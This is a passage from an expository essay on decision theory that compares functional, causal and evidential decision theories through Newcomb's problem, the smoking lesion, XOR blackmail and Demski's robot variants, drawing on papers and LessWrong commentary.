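A commenter on Schwarz's blog proposed a version with ordinary sums, which Schwarz tidied up. On Monday Alice pays Fred $20. On Friday she asks for $9 back, and convinces him that she would have paid him only $10 if she had worked out that he should refuse under FDT. Under FDT, Fred should return the $9, because that leaves him with $11 rather than $10. But Fred has $20 in his wallet and no obligation to Alice, and most people would probably keep all of it.

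### Precommitment

CDT and EDT agents would both commit themselves to one-boxing if someone warned them about the transparent boxes early enough. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it is rational to make such a commitment, it must also be rational to predictably act as though one had made it. An agent who does this doesn't need to bind herself in advance, and the approach also works for problems she didn't foresee.

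Some people find it natural to one-box even when they can see the money. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz reports that when he taught the ordinary problem to undergraduates, few of the one-boxers reasoned as EDT agents. They argued that committing to one box would make it likely that the predictor had put the million there. After some discussion, many of them agreed that this argument also supports one-boxing when both boxes are transparent. Schwarz gives no numbers, and the students had a teacher pressing them to be consistent, but his report suggests that people aren't drawn to one-boxing mainly by evidential reasoning.

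Schwarz accepts that an agent who knows which problem she will face should bind herself if she can. He denies that everyone should become a one-boxer as a precaution. His example is a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge. One box visibly contains $1,000. A demon has put $1,000,000 in a second, opaque box if it found that you would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and has left it empty if you would take one. Everybody takes both boxes in this game, but people who would one-box in Newcomb's problem leave with $1,000 and two-boxers leave with $1,001,000. Schwarz says we can't tell which disposition earns more without knowing which kind of demon is more common.

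One reader replied that we do know, because people constantly decide whether to trust us by predicting how we will treat them, and hardly anyone rewards us for being untrustworthy. This is the best reply available, but it makes the case for one-boxing depend on what the world happens to be like. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and other people, so ordinary cases of trust may not require a new decision theory.

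Yudkowsky and Soares could also call Newcomb's Revenge unfair. They count a problem as fair if the outcome depends only on how the agent does or would behave in that problem, and the payout in Newcomb's Revenge depends on behaviour in another one. This objection relies heavily on how we separate one problem from another. An agent who sees an empty box B has lost a million dollars because of what she would have done if she had seen a full one, and someone could call that a different problem too.

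The principle that one should carry out any plan worth making also has exceptions for a CDT agent. In a case from Schwarz's *Posts on: Decision Theory*, the agent can go through a left-hand door to a box containing $7, or through a right-hand door to a black box and a white box. A psychologist has put $10 in whichever of these two she thinks he would take. If he has no idea which that is, he values planning to go right and take black at $5, and likewise for white, so his best plan is to go left. Yet if he goes right, the psychologist will probably have foreseen which box he takes, and he can expect about $10. An FDT agent plans to go right and take the black box, expecting it to contain $10 because the psychologist can predict that plan. The case is awkward for the principle, but Yudkowsky and Soares could reasonably blame CDT instead.

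### The value of information

An EDT agent would pay not to see into box B. If she wears a blindfold and the predictor is 99% accurate about what she will do while wearing it, she takes one box and expects $990,000. With her eyes open she expects $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for the blindfold. Yudkowsky and Soares find this alarming because economists generally hold that a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off.

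Schwarz thinks this general claim, which the statistician I. J. Good tried to prove in 1967, is clearly false. It is certainly false when other people react to what you know. Nobody will bet against a card player who has openly looked at everyone's hand, so she may do better by not looking. The predictor likewise responds to what the agent would do after looking.

An FDT agent can look at the money without harm because she would one-box whatever she saw, and the predictor knows it. This is an advantage over EDT, but less of one over CDT, because once the predictor has left, a CDT agent sees no benefit in a blindfold and won't pay for one.

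### Who ends up richer

Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument is that FDT agents almost always see a full box, while CDT and EDT agents almost always see an empty one. They ask whether you would want a beloved daughter to follow a theory that leaves her poorer, or would instead hide the decision theory textbooks from her.

Schwarz replies that which theory does better depends on how you measure success. Among people looking at a full box, those who take both boxes get $1,000 more. He says CDT agents also do better when the box is empty, but his predictor forecasts whether people will one-box, without Drescher's condition that they see box B full. Under Drescher's rule, an FDT agent who sees an empty box also takes the $1,000, so the two theories tie. Schwarz agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a population, but he doesn't think this is the right test. He would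 rather compare how well agents do in each situation, however they came to be in it.

He also describes a case where he thinks FDT agents live worse lives. A man is deciding whether to have children, and knows that having them would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT ruled out having children, he might never have existed, so under FDT he should have them. Defenders replied that his father can't have faced quite the same choice, and that CDT only looks better because a CDT agent's existence isn't at stake. Schwarz answered that the man needs only some reason to believe that their situations matched. It is hard to say who is right without a worked-out method for deciding when two choices depend on the same function.

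Yudkowsky and Soares give little weight to the standard CDT argument that two-boxing is better whatever the predictor has done, because every theory can define "better whatever happens" in its own terms. Schwarz similarly objects to their claim that FDT agents win in all fair problems, because he thinks they tailored the definition of fairness to FDT. Both objections seem correct, and Schwarz admits that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

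The figures have the same pattern as the chewing-gum table, where chewers did better in each row but worse overall. Two-boxers do better in front of a full box and no worse in front of an empty one, but far worse overall, because most of them face an empty box. Nearly everyone thinks the comparison within each group is the right guide to whether to chew gum. A CDT theorist says the same about the boxes, but an FDT theorist disagrees, because a predictor, unlike a gene, models the agent's choice.

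## The smoking lesion and Demski's repair of it

The smoking lesion is the older form of Yudkowsky's chewing-gum problem. The philosopher Brian Skyrms published it in 1980, and Yudkowsky and Soares give it exact figures. The problem is set in an imaginary world where smoking is harmless. Some people have a lesion in an artery that makes them love smoking, and it gives 99% of them a fatal lung cancer. The same cancer affects 1% of people without the lesion. You can't find out whether you have the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you, and not dying of cancer is worth $1,000,000.

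Schwarz's *Realistic Newcomb Problems* gives the smoking lesion as an example of the "medical Newcomb problems" that some philosophers offer because intuitions about Newcomb's own problem are so divided. The arithmetic can be the same as in Newcomb's problem. If everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, an EDT agent values refraining at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and smoking at 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000, so she refrains. CDT and FDT agents both smoke, for the same reasons that CDT and TDT agents chew gum.

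### Whether an EDT agent would refrain

According to the tickle defence, the EDT agent has failed to take account of her own urge to smoke. Suppose half the population has the lesion, and 90% of these people feel an urge to smoke, compared with 10% of everyone else. Half of those who feel the urge smoke, whether or not they have the lesion, and nobody else does. Then 90% of smokers have the lesion, compared with about 37% of non-smokers. But among people who feel the urge, 90% have the lesion whether they smoke or not. Once an EDT agent notices her urge, smoking gives her no further evidence that she has the lesion, so she may as well smoke if she enjoys it.

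This works only if she can notice the urge and the lesion affects her choice only through that urge. If the lesion also weakened people's resistance to the urge, giving in would be further evidence that she has the lesion.

Several people argued on LessWrong in 2012 and 2013 over what EDT recommends here. One commenter pointed out that the story doesn't specify how the lesion makes people smoke. If it makes smoking more enjoyable, you can observe your own enjoyment and then smoke. If it affects only people who reason badly, a careful reasoner can ignore it. The commenter thought you should refrain only if the lesion makes people adopt a decision theory that tells them to smoke.

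Another contributor argued that the usual EDT agent makes a statistical mistake. She treats herself as a random member of the group of people who smoke, although her own smoking would result from particular reasoning. Rich people throw away more expensive things than poor people do, but someone who throws away her television in the hope of being rich learns nothing about how much money she has. The contributor argued that an agent should compare herself with people who acted for similar reasons, but admitted that he didn't know how similar the reasons had to be.

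A third commenter replied with a medical example. HIV patients who receive a certain drug treatment die more often than those who don't, because doctors give it to the sickest patients. The commenter argued that an EDT agent who looks at these death rates will withhold a treatment that works.

Suppose half the patients are very ill, and doctors treat 90% of these and 10% of the rest. Treatment cuts the death rate from 50% to 40% among the very ill, and from 5% to 4% among the others. Then 36.4% of treated patients die, against 9.5% of untreated ones. But an EDT doctor who can't tell how ill her patient is will be no more likely to treat a very ill patient than any other. She should therefore expect a 22% chance of death if she treats the patient and 27.5% if she doesn't, so she treats.

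The commenter's full example has two rounds of treatment. Doctors assign the first at random, then measure the patient's health and use the result to decide on the second. Comparing patients with the same measurement gives the wrong estimate of the treatments' combined effect, because the first treatment may have changed the measurement. EDT's defender answered by imagining an EDT agent making each decision in turn. She has no measurement to take into account until the second round, when it is the only thing that influenced the doctors' decisions. In both rounds her conditional probabilities match the causal ones.

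The critic answered that anyone who uses this knowledge of how doctors assign treatment is following CDT under another name. That seems too strict, since an EDT agent may use anything she knows to work out her conditional probabilities. But the critic was right that she can't get those probabilities from the death rates alone. Nobody in these threads had a general method for deriving probabilities about oneself from statistics about other people, and the standard verdict on EDT depends on such a method.

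### A population in which nobody smokes

Suppose everyone in the smoking lesion problem follows EDT and can't detect their own urges. EDT advises them not to smoke because smoking is correlated with the lesion. But if they all refrain, that correlation disappears, and they no longer have a reason to refrain.

Yudkowsky and Soares run into this when they try to write the problem out in full. They suppose that the lesion changes an agent's preferences, so that smoke-lovers value smoking at $1,000 and everyone else values it at −$1, and that the agent doesn't know which preferences she has. Their FDT agent therefore models two decision functions, one for each set of preferences. If she is a smoke-lover, she considers what would happen if the smoke-lover's function had a different output. A different output would change her behaviour only if she has the lesion, and would never change whether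 she has it. With a 50% chance of the lesion, the expected value of smoking is 0.5 × $11,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 = $500,500, and the expected value of refraining is $500,000.

An EDT agent in this model refrains from smoking only because she has false beliefs. For smoking to be a bad sign, she has to live among people who use some other decision procedure, without knowing that they do. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. The *smoking lesion* wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, recommends a version about toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection associated with cats. That version may be easier to follow, but it has the same problem with the correlation.

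Demski argues in *coherent care* (2026) that CDT has the same difficulty. If everyone follows CDT and knows that everyone does, they should all expect one another to smoke, so the reported statistics can't be right. Demski calls a problem "calibrated" for a decision procedure if the beliefs it gives the agent match what happens when agents use that procedure. He thinks the transparent Newcomb problem is calibrated and the smoking lesion isn't. A commenter had the opposite intuition, because an agent may resist a strong urge if the link between smoking and cancer is imperfect, whereas a perfect predictor seems to make it impossible for her to do anything unexpected.

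### Paying for good news

Yudkowsky and Soares wanted a case against EDT that the tickle defence couldn't answer, so they used XOR blackmail, which Soares and Benya Fallenstein had published in 2015. You hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor knows whether the rumour is true. It sends you a letter asking for $1,000 if either you have no termites and will pay, or you have termites and won't pay. You receive the letter.

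An EDT agent pays, because if she pays, her house must be free of termites and she loses $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Knowing her own urges perfectly doesn't help her, because given the letter, paying is still evidence that the house has no termites. CDT and FDT agents refuse, since paying doesn't get rid of termites.

*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) gives a case without a predictor. John's captors toss a fair coin and will torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is red 90% of the time after tails and 10% of the time after heads. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to make any later light red. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he knows he will always make the same choice when he sees red.

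John now sees a red light. If he is someone who doesn't pay, he should be 90% sure of torture. If he is someone who pays, he may be looking at a light that he rigged earlier, or at the second light after a green one he has forgotten. The red light is then weaker evidence of torture, and by one common way of counting such moments, his chance of torture is about 87%. An EDT agent who dreads torture enough will pay, although paying only makes the light less informative. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that this depends on a disputed view about memory loss. If John learns from a red light only that he sees red at least once, paying doesn't make torture look less likely.

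Both cases are awkward for EDT, but neither is a reason to prefer CDT if the agent can choose a policy in advance. Demski (2017) makes this point about XOR blackmail in *Smoking Lesion Steelman*. If the chance of termites is 1%, someone whose policy is to pay loses on average $10,000 to termites and $990 to the blackmailer, while someone whose policy is to refuse loses only the $10,000. An updateless EDT agent therefore refuses. She would refuse in John's position too, because before the coin toss the chance of torture is 50% under either policy. Demski therefore looked for a problem that CDT solves and updateless EDT doesn't.

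### Robots that don't know what they like

To "steelman" an argument is to build the strongest version of it. In Demski's version of the smoking lesion, robots have two separate parts. One holds the robot's beliefs, and the other combines those beliefs with a utility function to choose an act. The first part has no information about the utility function and can't observe the second as it runs. A robot can therefore act on its preferences without knowing what they are, and can learn about them only from what it does, which rules out the tickle defence.

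A factory has made equal numbers of two types of robot. Smoke-lovers value smoking at +10. The others value it at −1, because cigarettes cost money. Both types value being destroyed at −100. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys them all, whether or not they smoke. The robots know all this but have no access to the list.

| | Hunter destroys it | It survives |
|---|---|---|
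| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | +10 |
| Smoke-lover refrains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot refrains | −100 | 0 |

Each robot also explores, meaning it occasionally picks an act at random. Otherwise there might be no smokers, and an EDT robot couldn't calculate its chance of destruction given that it smokes. Exploring costs these robots at most the price of a cigarette, but according to *Musings on Exploration*, it is a bad idea to build exploration into real agents, because an agent that keeps trying everything will eventually do something irreversible.

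An EDT smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking and loses 1 for each percentage point added to its chance of destruction, so it smokes if smoking raises that chance by less than 10 points. If all the robots smoked only when exploring, smoking would not be evidence of anything, and every smoke-lover would want to smoke. But if they all did, smoking would be almost certain proof that the hunter was coming, and they would all refrain. They settle at the point where 60% of smokers are smoke-lovers and the hunter destroys about 50% of non-smokers. Since the two types are equally common, smoke-lovers must smoke 1.5 times as often as the others, for example 1.5% of the time if the others smoke 1% of the time.

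One commenter worked this out for any share n of smoke-lovers. Below 90%, they smoke k times as often as the exploration rate, where

k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²).

When n is 0.5, the fraction is 1/(4.5 − 2.5), so k is 1.5. When n is 0.8, k is 2.25. When n is above 0.9, non-smokers' risk is already so high that smoking can't add 10 percentage points. The proportion of smoke-lovers who smoke is then 10 − 9/n, or about 53% when n is 0.95. The commenter's computer simulation gave the same results.

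CDT smoke-lovers do better than EDT smoke-lovers. Each thinks it has a 50% chance of destruction whatever it does, so it expects −40 from smoking and −50 from refraining, and it smokes. The hunter then destroys it, leaving it with −90, while an EDT smoke-lover nearly always ends with −100. The problem is consistent even when every robot follows the same decision theory.

Choosing a policy in advance doesn't help the EDT robots, because they have made no observation that they could set aside. The hitchhiker can go back to the probabilities she had before the rescue, and the woman with the letter to those she had before it arrived. But a robot has had its utility function since it was built, and adopting a policy of smoking is as much a sign of being a smoke-lover as smoking is.

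A commenter suggested that the robots could write themselves a new program that follows CDT and consults their real utility function. Demski replied that the robots who dislike smoking wouldn't want to, because for all they know the new program would love smoking. They would rather write a dislike of smoking into the program by hand. But making that choice would be evidence of their type, so the original difficulty returns. The commenter agreed.

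Demski admits that this is a bad way to build an agent, and says he would prefer an example that didn't need such an agent. Another commenter tried to supply one. An agent can attempt a mission worth 100 if it succeeds and −1,000 if it fails, with even odds. It can first run a calculation that lowers its payoff by 10 and moves the odds of success to 1% or 99%. Calculating first is worth 34.5, and attempting the mission without calculating is worth −450. The commenter thought that an EDT agent would usually calculate but would sometimes skip the calculation, taking its own attempt as a sign that it had already calculated and got 99%. Demski pointed out that the agent knows it hasn't calculated anything. The commenter conceded, and decided that the example mainly showed how badly designed an agent has to be before CDT and EDT recommend different actions.

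### One robot's chances and another robot's tastes

Johannes Treutlein made the main objection in the comments. When an EDT smoke-lover considers the possibility that it isn't a smoke-lover, it still values the outcome as a smoke-lover would, so it multiplies the probability of being one type by the utility of the other. Treutlein thought that a robot uncertain of its tastes should value each possibility by the tastes it would then have. In Demski's case, that makes smoking worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 and refraining worth −50. Both types get these figures, so both smoke, and smoking isn't evidence of type. The robots who dislike smoking are each worse off by 1 because the calculation ignores their actual tastes.

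Treutlein also showed that the same kind of ignorance can make a CDT robot choose badly. Suppose the robots don't mind being destroyed, and smoking gives a smoke-lover 10 but later makes it ill, at a cost of 100. It should then smoke only if the hunter will destroy it before it falls ill. A CDT smoke-lover gives the hunter a 0.5 chance of coming, so it values smoking at 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40. Refraining is worth 0, so it refrains. The other robots never want to smoke, so an EDT smoke-lover reasons that if it smokes, the hunter is certainly coming. It therefore smokes and gets 10.

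Philosophers had argued in similar ways before. Andy Egan had used a smoking-lesion case to argue against CDT, and Ahmed (2010), in *Smokers and psychos*, replied that if the familiar Newcomb cases don't refute CDT, Egan's don't either.

One LessWrong commenter defended CDT by retelling Treutlein's case. A magic sword leads good people to heroic deeds, worth 10, and makes evil people itch for the rest of their lives. You don't know which you are, and half or more of the people around you are evil. Leaving the sword alone seems sensible even if you are good. You might feel a warm glow at the thought of wielding it and conclude that you are good, but the robots in Treutlein's case don't have that extra information.

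This is a good defence of CDT as advice to someone who has not yet formed an inclination. It is less convincing once choosing the sword would itself settle whether the agent is good, because everyone who chooses the sword is then good and the EDT agent isn't mistaken about anything.

FDT gives a smoke-lover the better result in both cases if we use Yudkowsky and Soares's diagram of the smoking lesion. Setting the smoke-lover's function to "smoke" changes what happens only if the robot is a smoke-lover. This makes smoking worth −45 and refraining −50 in Demski's case, and 5 and 0 in Treutlein's. The sword's defender could object that the calculation implicitly uses the robot's real tastes, since they determine which function the robot considers changing.

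Demski thought Treutlein's example was excellent and tried to find a rule that would handle both cases. In his first attempt, a robot compares each act with the alternative, using the probabilities it would have after choosing that act. In Demski's own problem, smoking gains 10 and refraining loses 10. In Treutlein's, smoking also gains 10, but Treutlein calculated that refraining gains at least 40, so the robot would still refrain. Demski then withdrew the claim.

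This way of arguing assumes that we know the right answers in advance. DiGiovanni (2026), in *How to not do decision theory backwards*, lists Demski's post among several works that judge theories by whether they match the writer's verdicts. DiGiovanni shares the intuition that one should smoke in the smoking lesion, but argues that the intuition isn't itself a reason. The reason behind it is that choosing well doesn't mean arranging to receive good news. Anyone who accepts this reason must ask whether it also counts against cooperating with an exact copy of oneself, which many of the same people favour. Treutlein rejects the usual verdict, arguing in *Did EDT get it right all along?* that EDT gives the correct answer in medical Newcomb problems.

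### Knowing what you will choose

Demski had almost given up on CDT by October 2017, when he wrote two follow-up posts. The first adds a more ordinary case, in which a football fan can never remember which team he supports but nearly always picks the right team when he buys merchandise on impulse. He is looking at mugs for several teams. If he follows EDT, he buys one, because whichever he picks is probably right. If he follows CDT, he leaves without one, because he thinks each mug is probably wrong. Demski concluded that EDT agents mistake evidence for influence, and that CDT agents discard the evidence along with the influence.

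Demski's new rule was to choose an act only if it would still have the best effects once you knew you had chosen it. In the second post he recognized this as ratifiability, a condition the philosopher Richard Jeffrey had introduced decades earlier. Demski's smoke-lovers smoke under this rule, since smoking is worth 10 more to them whatever they expect to do. In Treutlein's version, smoke-lovers do whichever they expect to do. The rule therefore allows both the better act and the worse one, and Demski found no satisfactory way to choose between them.

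In some problems no act passes the test. In a guessing game against someone who can predict you, you will want to make whichever move you don't expect to make. Demski therefore let agents choose at random with fixed probabilities, and required them to know those probabilities. An EDT agent who knows them learns almost nothing from her own act, so she usually chooses as a CDT agent would. Demski described this as a very strong form of the tickle defence. It has the same drawback as Eells's version, because the agent now takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem unless the predictor can foresee even her random choices.

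Lewis thought that a decision theory should also advise people who don't know themselves this well. Demski answers in *coherent care* that agents who can't look inside themselves can still learn from experience how they tend to behave, and that this is enough for the tickle defence. EDT still has a problem with agents that have no such experience, such as a new robot deciding whether to smoke for the first time.
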